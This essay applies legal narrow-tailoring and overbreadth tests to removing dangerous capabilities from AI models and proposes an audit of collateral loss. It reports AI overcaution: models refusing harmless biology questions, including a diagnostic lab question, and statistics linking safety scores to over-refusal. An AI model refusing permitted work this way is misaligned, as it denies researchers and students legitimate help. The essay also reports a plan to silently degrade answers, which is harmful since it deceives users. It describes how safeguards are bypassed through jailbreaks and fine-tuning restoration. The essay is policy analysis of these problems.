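# Judging when the removal of dangerous AI capabilities costs too much legitimate use: tests from the law of narrow tailoring

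## What capability removal takes away, and what courts mean by narrow tailoring

Large AI models can help with biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of that help would be useful to someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. Developers and governments therefore look for ways to remove the dangerous abilities. Capability removal is any measure meant to stop a model from giving a dangerous kind of help, whether by changing what the model knows or by blocking its outputs. Virologists, nurses, students and network administrators rely on the same knowledge for legitimate purposes, so a removal aimed at attackers usually takes something from these users too. Collateral loss is the legitimate ability or use that disappears in this way.

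In June 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and a safety filter passed the question to a less capable model. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

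Someone who gets the definition of protein from a weaker model loses very little. The loss is larger in a case from *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im, a researcher's blog. Laboratories can look for the cause of an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample, but the sample contains far more of the patient's DNA than the microbe's. One remedy is to burst the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and digest the released DNA with an enzyme. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a prompt asking how saponin does this and why the method works best in a salty solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick graded the answers, giving two of the open-weight models 85% and Opus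 5 75%.

One prompt and one judge cannot establish how often this happens. But the case casts doubt on the block's benefit as well as showing that it hinders legitimate use. A block protects the public only where the model offers uplift, meaning more help to a malicious user than other available tools give, and here another tool gave a good answer for five cents. The blog's author also found the filters erratic. In a single week, Opus refused the question "what is a *k*-mer?" (a stretch of genetic sequence *k* letters long) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses, which suggests that a filter can block too much and too little at the same time.

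A developer could avoid any collateral loss of legitimate use by removing nothing, or prevent all dangerous help by never releasing the model. Between those extremes, safety and loss have so far tended to rise together. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 leading systems, between a model's safety score and the rate at which it refuses harmless requests. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.) This does not prove that caution requires so many harmless requests to be refused, but it does suggest that most developers have accepted more of these refusals to gain safety, and that someone ought to check whether they have accepted too many.

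Courts have long faced a similar problem when a rule with a good purpose also restricts people who do no harm. They examine how closely the rule fits its purpose and what else the rule-maker could have done, so applying their tests to a model requires some knowledge of how capability removal works.

### Five points at which developers intervene

A model gets its knowledge from the text it is trained on, so the earliest place to intervene is that text. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never learns from them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) attributes data filtering's resistance to fine-tuning to this absence of knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, which an attacker may use to try to bring an ability back.

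Filtering training data has limits, though. A developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but not the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule, because a model infers that from many documents. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make this point about every attempt to remove knowledge by removing data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a model may reconstruct a lost ability by combining harmless facts it kept. Filtering is also hard to reverse for anyone who needs the knowledge. If a vetted biosecurity laboratory needs a model that knows advanced virology, the developer has to train a second one, which would be prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading systems. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a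 blunt instrument" for this reason.

Roland and colleagues designed a method to avoid the second training run. They add small blocks of neurons, called modules, to each layer of the network, with one set for each dangerous subject. When virology text comes up in training, both the shared part of the network and the virology module process it, but the shared part learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the team's main experiment on realistic data), while the module always does. As a result, knowledge of virology ends up mostly in its own module. The developer can then delete that module, which removes the ability, or leave it switched on for a trusted customer. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible configurations.

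To measure how much knowledge remained after a module was deleted, the researchers compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. They calculated what fraction of the ordinary model's training would have produced equal skill at predicting text on the subject. They began with children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for one topic deleted, the model did as well on that topic as the ordinary model had done after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen those stories reached 65%. Both figures are far above zero because general skill with stories carries over to an unfamiliar topic, so even "absent" knowledge is a matter of degree. The method is also at an early stage. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have, and the researchers measured text prediction instead of practical tasks. Anthropic, whose staff took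 part in the research, has not used the method in any of its production models.

In machine unlearning, the developer adjusts a finished model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that the model loses the chosen knowledge but performs as before on everything else. One simple technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model gets worse, not better, at predicting the unwanted text. Unlearning is difficult because, as Bogen and colleagues explain, nobody can find a single fact in a model's weights and delete it like an entry in a database.

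Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model. Roland and colleagues gave their models a little further training on the removed subjects, about half a million tokens (words or fragments of words). The ability came back more readily after unlearning than after filtering or deleting a module. Unlearned knowledge is therefore better described as blocked than as absent. But the block is inside the weights, so to lift it for one user, the developer would have to keep a copy of the earlier model and run both.

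Refusal training changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge in place. The developer trains the model on examples of dangerous requests until it declines them. An attacker who finds the right wording, known as a jailbreak, can still get at the knowledge. The refusals are built into the weights that serve every user, so an exception for one user requires either a separately trained version or training that makes the model respond to information about who is asking.

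The last place to intervene is outside the model, with a safety classifier. This is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers, flags the dangerous ones and triggers a block. The developer decides what the user then receives, which may be a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, called a fallback. Here too the model keeps the knowledge, and the safeguard only blocks access to it. The developer also decides how cautious the classifier should be. Anthropic describes a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless but that its classifier deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. On its support pages, Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad".

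A classifier is the easiest of the five measures to lift for one person, because the developer can loosen it for a single account without changing the model. The developer can therefore offer verified access, in which it checks users' identity and purpose and then gives them capabilities that it denies to others. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists works this way.

Users do not always know that a developer has cut back what they get. When Fable 5 launched, users saw a notice if their biology or cybersecurity questions went to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to weaken its answers to requests about building leading AI models, an estimated 0.03% of traffic, without telling users. Critics objected that users could no longer trust what they received, and the company soon replaced the hidden measure with a downgrade that users were told about.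 Secrecy makes collateral loss harder to judge, because users cannot report a loss they cannot see and outsiders cannot count it.

The measures that are hardest for an attacker to undo are usually also the hardest for a developer to lift for a vetted virologist. Filtering the training data is hard to reverse in both cases. A developer can turn off a classifier for the virologist at once, but a sufficiently clever attacker can get past it. Deletable modules may avoid this trade-off if they work at full scale.

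### How courts judge a rule that reaches too far

American courts developed their tests for overly broad rules largely in free speech cases under the First Amendment. Judges examine some kinds of rules more closely than others. Strict scrutiny, the most demanding level, applies mainly to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, so the law fails if an equally effective but less restrictive measure was available.

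Intermediate scrutiny applies mainly to laws that restrict speech without regard to its content, such as limits on noise. *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (Valeska, 2026) gives the general formula, which requires the law to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive rule possible.

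Both levels of scrutiny require narrow tailoring, meaning that a restriction must fit its purpose closely and not burden much more than that purpose needs. Under strict scrutiny, a restriction fails if a less burdensome alternative would serve the purpose equally well. Intermediate scrutiny allows a somewhat looser fit. A related fault is overbreadth, which means that a rule forbids a substantial amount of protected activity relative to what it may properly forbid. A court can strike down an overbroad rule as a whole, even if a better-drafted rule could have prohibited the challenger's own conduct.

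Valeska argues that intermediate scrutiny is more than a formality, although many scholars call it one because of the leeway it allows. In 434 federal appeal decisions from 2006 to 2025, people challenging a restriction won about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 27% in an earlier study covering 1983 to 2005. Judges also increasingly asked for evidence in the record and for reasons why narrower options would not work. This improvement could be reversed, because the test's loose wording still allows a court to recite its parts without doing the analysis. Valeska sees signs of this in two Supreme Court decisions from 2025.

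All of these ideas appear in one case about litter, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schneider v. State* (1939). Los Angeles, Milwaukee and Worcester, Massachusetts, had each forbidden people to hand out leaflets in the street. Los Angeles police arrested someone with more than three hundred handbills advertising a meeting about the war in Spain. Milwaukee police arrested a picketer outside a meat market, and Worcester police arrested a group announcing a protest over unemployment insurance. Some passers-by in Worcester had dropped their leaflets, leaving about thirty on the ground. Nobody accused the people handing them out of littering, but the local courts convicted them on the theory that giving out leaflets leads to litter.

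The cities had a legitimate aim, and their bans served it, since leaflets that were never handed out could not become litter. The bans would have passed a test of effectiveness alone. But they fit the aim poorly, because they stopped all leaflets, including those that people wanted and took home, in order to stop the few that people dropped. In later terms, this is a failure of narrow tailoring, and because only a small share of leaflets became litter, it also looks like overbreadth. The U.S. Supreme Court held that keeping the streets clean was not a good enough reason to stop a person from handing literature to someone willing to receive it, and that cities had to accept any extra cleaning that resulted.

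The authorities also had an obvious alternative, which was to punish the people who threw paper on the street. The Court treated the availability of other means as a reason to reject the bans, although the lawyers defending the Los Angeles ban had argued that it was "beside the issue" whether other means might prevent litter. Two decades later, in *Talley v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court summed up *Schneider* as a case in which the authorities had other ways to reach their legitimate aims.

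Two of the cities' defences closely resemble arguments about AI. Milwaukee said its police arrested a distributor only when litter had in fact resulted. The Court answered that the ordinance was invalid even on that reading, so restrained enforcement did not make an overly broad rule valid. Los Angeles and Worcester said people could still hand out leaflets elsewhere. The Court replied that a person does not lose the right to speak in a suitable place because another place remains open. A developer makes much the same argument as these two cities when it sends a biologist to a weaker model or observes that other companies' models will answer. Later doctrine gives this argument more weight. Under one common form of intermediate scrutiny, a rule about the time, place or manner of speech must leave open ample alternative channels, so their existence counts in the rule's favour but is not enough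 on its own to uphold it.

The case takes its name from a fourth dispute, over a permit rule in Irvington, New Jersey. The town required anyone who went door to door with literature to get a police permit first. Applicants had to supply fingerprints and a photograph, and the police chief had to refuse anyone he found not to be of good character. Schneider, a Jehovah's Witness, refused on religious grounds to apply. The town said it wanted to prevent fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the town could punish fraud and trespass directly, and that it could not justify the permit rule by calling those means "less efficient and convenient."

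Irvington's permit resembles verified access because both exempt approved people from a general restriction. A permit does not automatically fix an overbroad rule, because the checking is itself a burden and much depends on who decides and by what criteria. Courts have accepted permits with tighter limits. Valeska cites *Cox v. New Hampshire*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for parades because officials could consider only time, place and manner. The Court also upheld a ban on "loud and raucous" sound trucks in *Kovacs v. Cooper* because it covered only the most intrusive kind of amplification.

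The least restrictive means test usually counts only alternatives that work equally well, but in *Schneider* the Court accepted alternatives that might work less well. That is easy to accept for litter, because the worst outcome is a dirtier street. A slightly less effective safeguard against biological weapons, however, may let through the one request that matters. An auditor who applies these cases to AI therefore has to decide how much protection an alternative can give up and still count.

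Reading the modern tests into *Schneider* is hindsight, too. The justices of 1939 did not yet speak of levels of scrutiny, and the legal scholar Thomas Emerson thought they announced a balancing test without really balancing anything. They simply told the cities to punish the litterers. The case is still a useful illustration because its facts raise all the modern questions.

### From the tests to an audit

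The First Amendment restrains governments, so it generally does not bind a company that blocks biology questions on its own model. For such a company, the tests are borrowed criteria, but they could apply directly if a government imposed the removal. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American law might treat government limits on releasing AI models. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects what people create with language models, but probably not the models' weights.

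The criteria are worth borrowing because engineers can measure much of what they cover. Valeska recommends that courts examine, in every case, the interest behind the restriction, the proof that the restriction serves it, the burden on speech, and the alternatives. The proportionality test used in Europe, Canada and human rights law has a similar structure, in which a court asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and worth its burden.

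Researchers have already built some of the measurement tools. In May 2026, *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, tested 19 leading models on 141 biology prompts, grouped in sets that kept the task the same and varied only the level of biological risk. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, too wide a spread for all their refusal policies to fit the danger well. Barez and colleagues list the properties that researchers should check after unlearning, including whether harmless abilities survive and whether an attacker can easily restore the removed ones. Roland and colleagues used a comparison with an ordinary model's training, which offers a common scale for what a model has lost and kept.

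These measurements alone cannot show when a loss is too large, and courts have never had such measurements when applying the legal tests. The six-step audit below combines the two. It is a proposal that no authority has adopted as a standard.

1. Define the harm and test the effect. The auditor starts from a hazard specification, a written statement of the tasks that the removal is to prevent and of those it must leave alone. Tests then show whether the removal makes the forbidden tasks harder for someone who also has other tools. A removal that fails here has no benefit to set against its costs, as if the cities had banned leaflets and the streets had stayed just as dirty.

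2. Count the wrongful blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks. The overblocking rate is the share of all blocks that fall on legitimate requests, which comes closer to what a court asks about overbreadth.

3. Measure the lost knowledge. A model that has forgotten something may give a poor answer without refusing, and a count of blocks will miss it. The auditor therefore tests the model on forget data (text on the knowledge to be removed), retain data (text on everything to be kept) and adjacent data (text on the kept subjects that lie closest to the removed one).

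4. Compare the alternatives. The developer has to show why a narrower filter, a deletable module or verified access would not give the same protection at a lower cost to legitimate users. This is the question that the lawyers for Los Angeles wanted the Court to ignore.

5. Weigh the remainder. Some loss will be left even after the developer has chosen the least restrictive measure that works, and somebody has to decide whether the protection is worth it.

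6. Keep a record. The developer writes down the specification, the test results, the alternatives it rejected and its reasons, so that an outsider can check the decision and reopen it when the model or its rivals change.

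## Define the harm and test whether the removal reduces it

In 1992 the U.S. Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast television stations, fearing that the stations would otherwise lose their audiences and close. The companies sued because the rule took away channels they wanted to fill themselves. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that preserving free local television was an important aim. But according to the summary in Pepperdine University's *Constitutional Law Cases*, four justices held that the government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will in fact relieve them.

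The government had not yet shown this, so the Court sent the case back. vLex's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997) describes the 18 months of further fact-finding that followed. The case then returned to the Court, and five of the nine justices upheld the rule.

The same two questions apply to removing a capability. Biological weapons are terrible, but a particular model might not help anyone make one, and blocking its answers might not leave an attacker worse off.

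Courts sometimes accept less proof when the danger concerns national security. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) was about a federal law against giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organizations. American activists wanted to teach members of one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Six justices did not require the government to prove that these lessons would lead to an attack. They accepted its judgment that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate, reasoning that a government trying to prevent attacks must often rely on informed predictions. According to Justia's summary of the case, the three dissenting justices thought Congress had not reached conclusions clear enough to deserve so much deference.

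Other restrictions need much stronger proof. If the government classified AI research to stop its publication, Mark and Scher expect courts would presume this unconstitutional. The government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Like the government in *Holder*, a developer that blocks virology answers is trying to prevent a rare catastrophe and cannot wait for one to happen to prove its case. But the justices deferred partly because Congress and the executive have special expertise in foreign affairs, and a company judging its own product has a weaker claim to such trust. Under the proposed audit, a developer may therefore act on a prediction when the possible harm is grave, but it must write the prediction down in a form that evidence could refute and set a date for checking it.

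### Writing the hazard specification

A prediction about "virology" is too vague to test. A hazard specification makes it testable by stating which tasks to prevent, what kind of person the removal is meant to stop, and how much uplift justifies a block. The table compares a one-word specification with a bounded one. Both are illustrative, including the threshold in the last row.

| | "Virology" | Bounded version |
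|---|---|---|
| Tasks to prevent | Any help with virology | Planning or troubleshooting work to make a virus on an official list of dangerous pathogens; designing changes that would help such a virus spread or evade vaccines; getting around the safety checks of companies that sell DNA |
| Tasks to leave alone | None named | Explaining how viruses infect cells; diagnosing patients; designing vaccines; tracking outbreaks; working with the harmless viruses used in gene therapy |
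| Actor | Anyone | A person with a biology degree and an ordinary laboratory, but no expert help |
| Uplift that justifies a block | None required | The model at least doubles this person's chance of completing the task, compared with the internet and other available models |

Joshua Quick's question about using saponin to find microbes in a patient's sample concerns diagnosis, so under the bounded version it should clearly be left alone. A reviewer using the one-word version could argue either way.

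The choice of actor affects the result more than it may seem to. A beginner may be unable to spot a model's mistakes, while a trained virologist can correct them but needs less help. Testing one may therefore reveal little about the other. A developer worried about both should write two specifications and test each.

Governments can also draw lines by task. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes export controls that China proposed in October 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, but only restrict exports of tools that help find vulnerabilities. This distinction makes sense because defenders need to find flaws in their own software but rarely need new malware.

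### Testing whether reviewers read it the same way

A list of tasks can still be unclear. American courts strike down a law as void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Such a law gives no fair notice of what it forbids and invites arbitrary enforcement, because police and judges have to decide what it means. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that forbade groups to gather on sidewalks and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by. People differ about what annoys them, so nobody could know in advance whether a gathering was legal.

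The terrorism law in *Holder* survived a similar challenge. Congress had defined "training" as teaching a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge, and the Court thought ordinary people could apply that definition. The same distinction would be useful in a hazard specification. Explaining how viruses replicate conveys general knowledge, while troubleshooting someone's failed experiment is closer to teaching a specific skill.

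With an AI model, the users need notice, and the enforcers are the staff and AI systems that decide which requests to block. A biologist whose model refuses to define a *k*-mer but discusses the genomes of dangerous viruses has reason to complain on both grounds, because she could not have predicted the refusal and the enforcement looks arbitrary.

Researchers can measure this kind of disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) draws 56 rules from the published principles that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Each was reworded as a plain requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open-weight models then judged whether each response in real conversations between people and chatbots complied with a given rule.

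For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. A requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" produced disagreement in more than 85% of them. All five judges tended to read rules broadly. If the systems that enforce a hazard specification do the same, a vague prohibition will tend to block too much rather than too little.

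One of the two remedies the team tried was to tell every judge how to read a rule, for example narrowly or in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, across 5,000 conversations, judges disagreed the most or nearly the most when they had no such instruction, though not every instruction helped with every rule.

The other remedy was to reword the rule. A single model read each rule in 12 ways, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty scored 0.265. When the researchers changed it to "must not promote or condone" them, the score fell to 0.027, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A strict reader might say that a cake recipe breaks the first rule because it does not oppose torture,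 but nobody would say that the recipe condones it.

However, agreement does not make a rule correct. He and colleagues warn that their rewording may not preserve what the rule's author intended, and they asked seven people to check whether it had changed the meaning. The judges in the first experiment came from only three model families, so they may make the same mistakes. The rules were also general ethical principles, which are probably harder to apply than a list of laboratory tasks.

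The method still suggests a simple test for a hazard specification. Five reviewers, including some who work in the field, independently read the same 200 requests and mark each as forbidden or allowed. The requests should come from near the boundary, because easy cases would make any rule look clear. The auditor then counts the requests on which the reviewers disagree and calculates the average entropy. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72, and a three-to-two split has 0.97. The counts in this table are illustrative.

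| Specification | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two | Requests that split the panel | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Virology" | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Bounded version | 170 | 20 | 10 | 15% | 0.12 |

The developer should rewrite any item that causes many of the disagreements and run the test again with new requests. If reviewers still cannot agree, users cannot be expected to know where the line is, and a classifier cannot be expected to apply it correctly. The test does not measure whether a rule is too broad, though. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly on how to apply a rule against answering any question about biology, but that rule would still be far too broad.

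### What the evidence on uplift shows

A clearly specified danger may still be one that the model does not create. To find out whether it does, testers need to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory.

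Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks without training. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus involved was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

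Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model can describe a technique, but a video may be better at showing a beginner what healthy cells look like.

This is evidence against large uplift for beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The people with AI did better on several other measures. For instance, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

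Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the central tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35 times. The group without AI had a 6.6% success rate, so this range implies a success rate with AI of about 5% to 15%. The trial is therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering beginners or more than doubling the number who succeed. A court that followed *Turner* might find this evidence too weak to show a real harm, while one that followed *Holder* might accept it because even one success could do serious harm.

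The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. The real task is harder than the one tested, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But people who are better at using AI might get more from it. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

In computer security, the evidence for uplift is stronger. A model that can write and run code can carry out much of an attack itself, so the user's lack of skill is no longer an obstacle. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving part of the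 Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The American closed models in that comparison were tested without the safeguards that the publicly sold versions have. Testing this way shows what a model could do for an attacker who got past every safeguard. To measure the uplift that an ordinary malicious user gets, testers also have to try the version that user can reach.

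### Removing knowledge and suppressing outputs

Once testers have shown that a model gives uplift, they have to check whether the removal takes it away. The right check depends on the method used. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, in the narrow sense of taking the influence of certain training data out of a model, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. Either can succeed while the other fails, though people often treat them as two ways to get the same result.

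Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which might still draw something very like him. The removal would then have worked as intended without preventing the output. An output filter could catch many of the drawings, but the model would still be able to make them. Even a perfect filter could not control what someone later did with an innocent-looking answer.

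For removal in the narrow sense, researchers often call training a new model without the unwanted data the "gold standard". As the Spiderman example shows, the standard is imperfect, but such a model is a useful benchmark for the first check in the proposed audit. The auditor gives three models the same test of the tasks in the hazard specification: the original model, the model after removal, and one that never learned the material. The share of the hazard removed is then

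(score before − score after) ÷ (score before − score of the model that never learned it).

Suppose the original model scores 80%, the treated model 45% and a model that never learned the material 30%. The removal has eliminated 35 of a possible 50 points, or 70% of the hazard. If the weights will be public, the auditor should repeat the test after a capable team has tried to restore the ability. If the treated model then scores 70%, the removal has eliminated only 10 of the 50 points, or 20%. The result should include both figures, because the first measures the reduction in hazard from a casual user and the second from a determined attacker.

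Comparing the score with 30% instead of zero also protects legitimate users. The model that never learned the material gets some answers right through general scientific knowledge, which the specification says to keep. To push the score down to zero, a developer would have to damage that knowledge too. If the treated model scores well below 30%, the removal has probably taken away more than its target.

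A developer could avoid the cost of training a second large model by training two smaller ones, one with the dangerous material and one without, and using them to estimate how much of the score depends on that material. The estimate would be rough, because larger models may be better at inferring what they were never taught.

Suppression needs a different test, which measures how often testers can get the knowledge out of the model and how much skill and time they need. The audit record also includes a severity grade for bypasses, based on four criteria.

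### When the same help is available elsewhere

A removal that passes the first check may still not protect anyone if attackers can get equally good help from another model. Courts call a rule underinclusive when it fails to address much of the harm that supposedly justifies it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. California relied on studies that linked such games to aggression, but the state's own expert had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the law did not restrict. The law also let a minor play any of the games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved.

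The Court struck the law down, saying that such large gaps raised doubts about whether California was really pursuing its stated aim. An auditor could object more simply that if the games add nothing to the effect cartoons already have on children, banning them burdens shops and players without reducing aggression.

This argument has a limit, because otherwise nobody could take a first step against a problem. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), a judicial candidate had signed a letter asking for campaign donations, which Florida's rules forbade. She pointed out that the rules still let candidates' campaign committees ask for money and let candidates send thank-you notes to donors. The Court upheld the ban by five votes to four, holding that a state need not address every part of a problem at once and that Florida had reasonably targeted the conduct most likely to damage confidence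 in judges. A partial removal can be justified in the same way if it covers the most dangerous help.

The second check in the audit therefore compares the best help an attacker can get before and after the removal, counting every model within reach. For example, in October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had taken material related to cyberattacks out of the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general coding skill. Moonshot was about to publish the weights, after which it could no longer monitor users or update a filter, so it could not depend on suppression outside the model. According to AsiaOne, the company said that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

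As Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor, K3, solved only 33.3%.

By the first check, the removal was modest. The uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points, or 83%. Most of the gain in hacking ability apparently came from training that Moonshot did not regard as cyberattack material, such as general coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training added, so it probably also inherited whatever K3 already knew about attacks. Because K3 had already learned some of the material, these figures can't show exactly what share of the hazard the cut removed. But the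 cut did double the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter to an attacker who needs several steps in a row to succeed.

The second check shows a smaller reduction, because an attacker could switch to another open model. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had released the uncut Kimi, the best open model in this comparison would have scored 90.5%. The removal therefore lowered the best available score by 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 points that Kimi lost. On these figures Moonshot achieved its stated aim, since the uncut model would have outscored DeepSeek's and the released one did not. But the other 4.7 points that Kimi lost gave no extra protection on this test.

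Losing those points may still have harmed legitimate users, because network defenders use many of the same skills. Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organizations check old software that gets little attention. A test of attacks does not measure how much of that defensive ability the model lost.

An average score is a crude way to compare what two models offer an attacker. Kimi might solve tasks that DeepSeek cannot, or be easier to use in a long attack, and then the removal would have protected people more than the calculation suggests. If every developer relied on the same comparison, Moonshot could also decline to remove anything because DeepSeek offers the same help, and DeepSeek could decline because Moonshot does. *Williams-Yulee* suggests why the auditor should not reject a removal only because another model offers the same help. The record should give both the reduction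 achieved now and the reduction that would follow if comparable developers did the same. For Kimi, the second figure could be as much as 9.5 points.

The result of the second check also changes over time. British government testers earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. A block on a leading closed model may therefore lose much of its value within half a year, but it keeps restricting legitimate users until somebody lifts it. The gap also varies by task. K3 failed all 41 browser tasks in July 2026, so the safeguards on closed models that could do about half of them still blocked a capability that users could not get from K3. An auditor should repeat the check for each task in the specification whenever a strong open model appears.

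## Count the legitimate requests that are blocked

Removing an AI capability can reduce a real danger and still block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. In American law this problem is called overbreadth, and fifty years of cases give some guidance on what to count.

### When overbreadth becomes substantial

Almost every rule affects a few people it shouldn't, so courts need a way to tell when that flaw is serious. The modern test comes from *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973). Oklahoma restricted the political activities of its civil servants, and three employees were charged with asking colleagues to contribute to their superior's campaign. They argued that the whole law was invalid because it might also punish someone for wearing a campaign button. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that a law is invalid for overbreadth only if its improper applications are substantial when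 "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep".

A law failed this test in *United States v. Stevens*, a 2010 U.S. Supreme Court case. Congress wanted to stop "crush videos", in which people torture small animals to death. But its law also covered pictures of an animal being wounded or killed in other ways, if the act was illegal where someone made, sold or possessed the picture. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so selling a hunting magazine there could break the law. The market for hunting pictures is far larger than the one for crush videos. According to Chief Justice Roberts, the government did not seriously dispute that the law's improper applications far outnumbered its proper ones.

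The result depends heavily on how a court reads the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023) involved a man who took nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through "adult adoption". Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. An appeals court struck down the law, partly because it might cover someone who told a tourist that overstaying her visa was unlikely to have serious consequences. The Supreme Court gave "encourage" and "induce" their narrower criminal-law meaning, which is to intentionally solicit or assist a specific unlawful act. It upheld the law because that reading did not cover people like the tourist's adviser.

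The justices also noticed that Hansen could not name one prosecution for protected speech in the 70 years since Congress passed the law's predecessor. Improper applications have to be "realistic, not fanciful", and unless the ratio is lopsided, courts deal with them one at a time. An auditor can apply the same standard of realism by treating a block that a real virologist ran into as better evidence than an odd question that a critic invented. The auditor needs the hazard specification before counting, because nobody can call a block wrongful without knowing what the developer meant to prevent.

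The most recent major case, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large Internet platforms could moderate their users' posts. Lower courts had judged the laws mainly by their effect on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both states' cases back because the laws might also apply to other services, such as direct messaging. A court has to work out everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and compare those with the rest. EPIC's *Far from a Punt*, an analysis by a privacy organization, calls this "a dizzying burden". In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an order against a Mississippi law because the trial judge had not done this factual work.

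Testing a safety classifier only with English questions in a chat window repeats the lower courts' mistake. People also use models in other languages, through coding tools and through software that sends thousands of requests automatically, and the classifier may perform differently in each setting.

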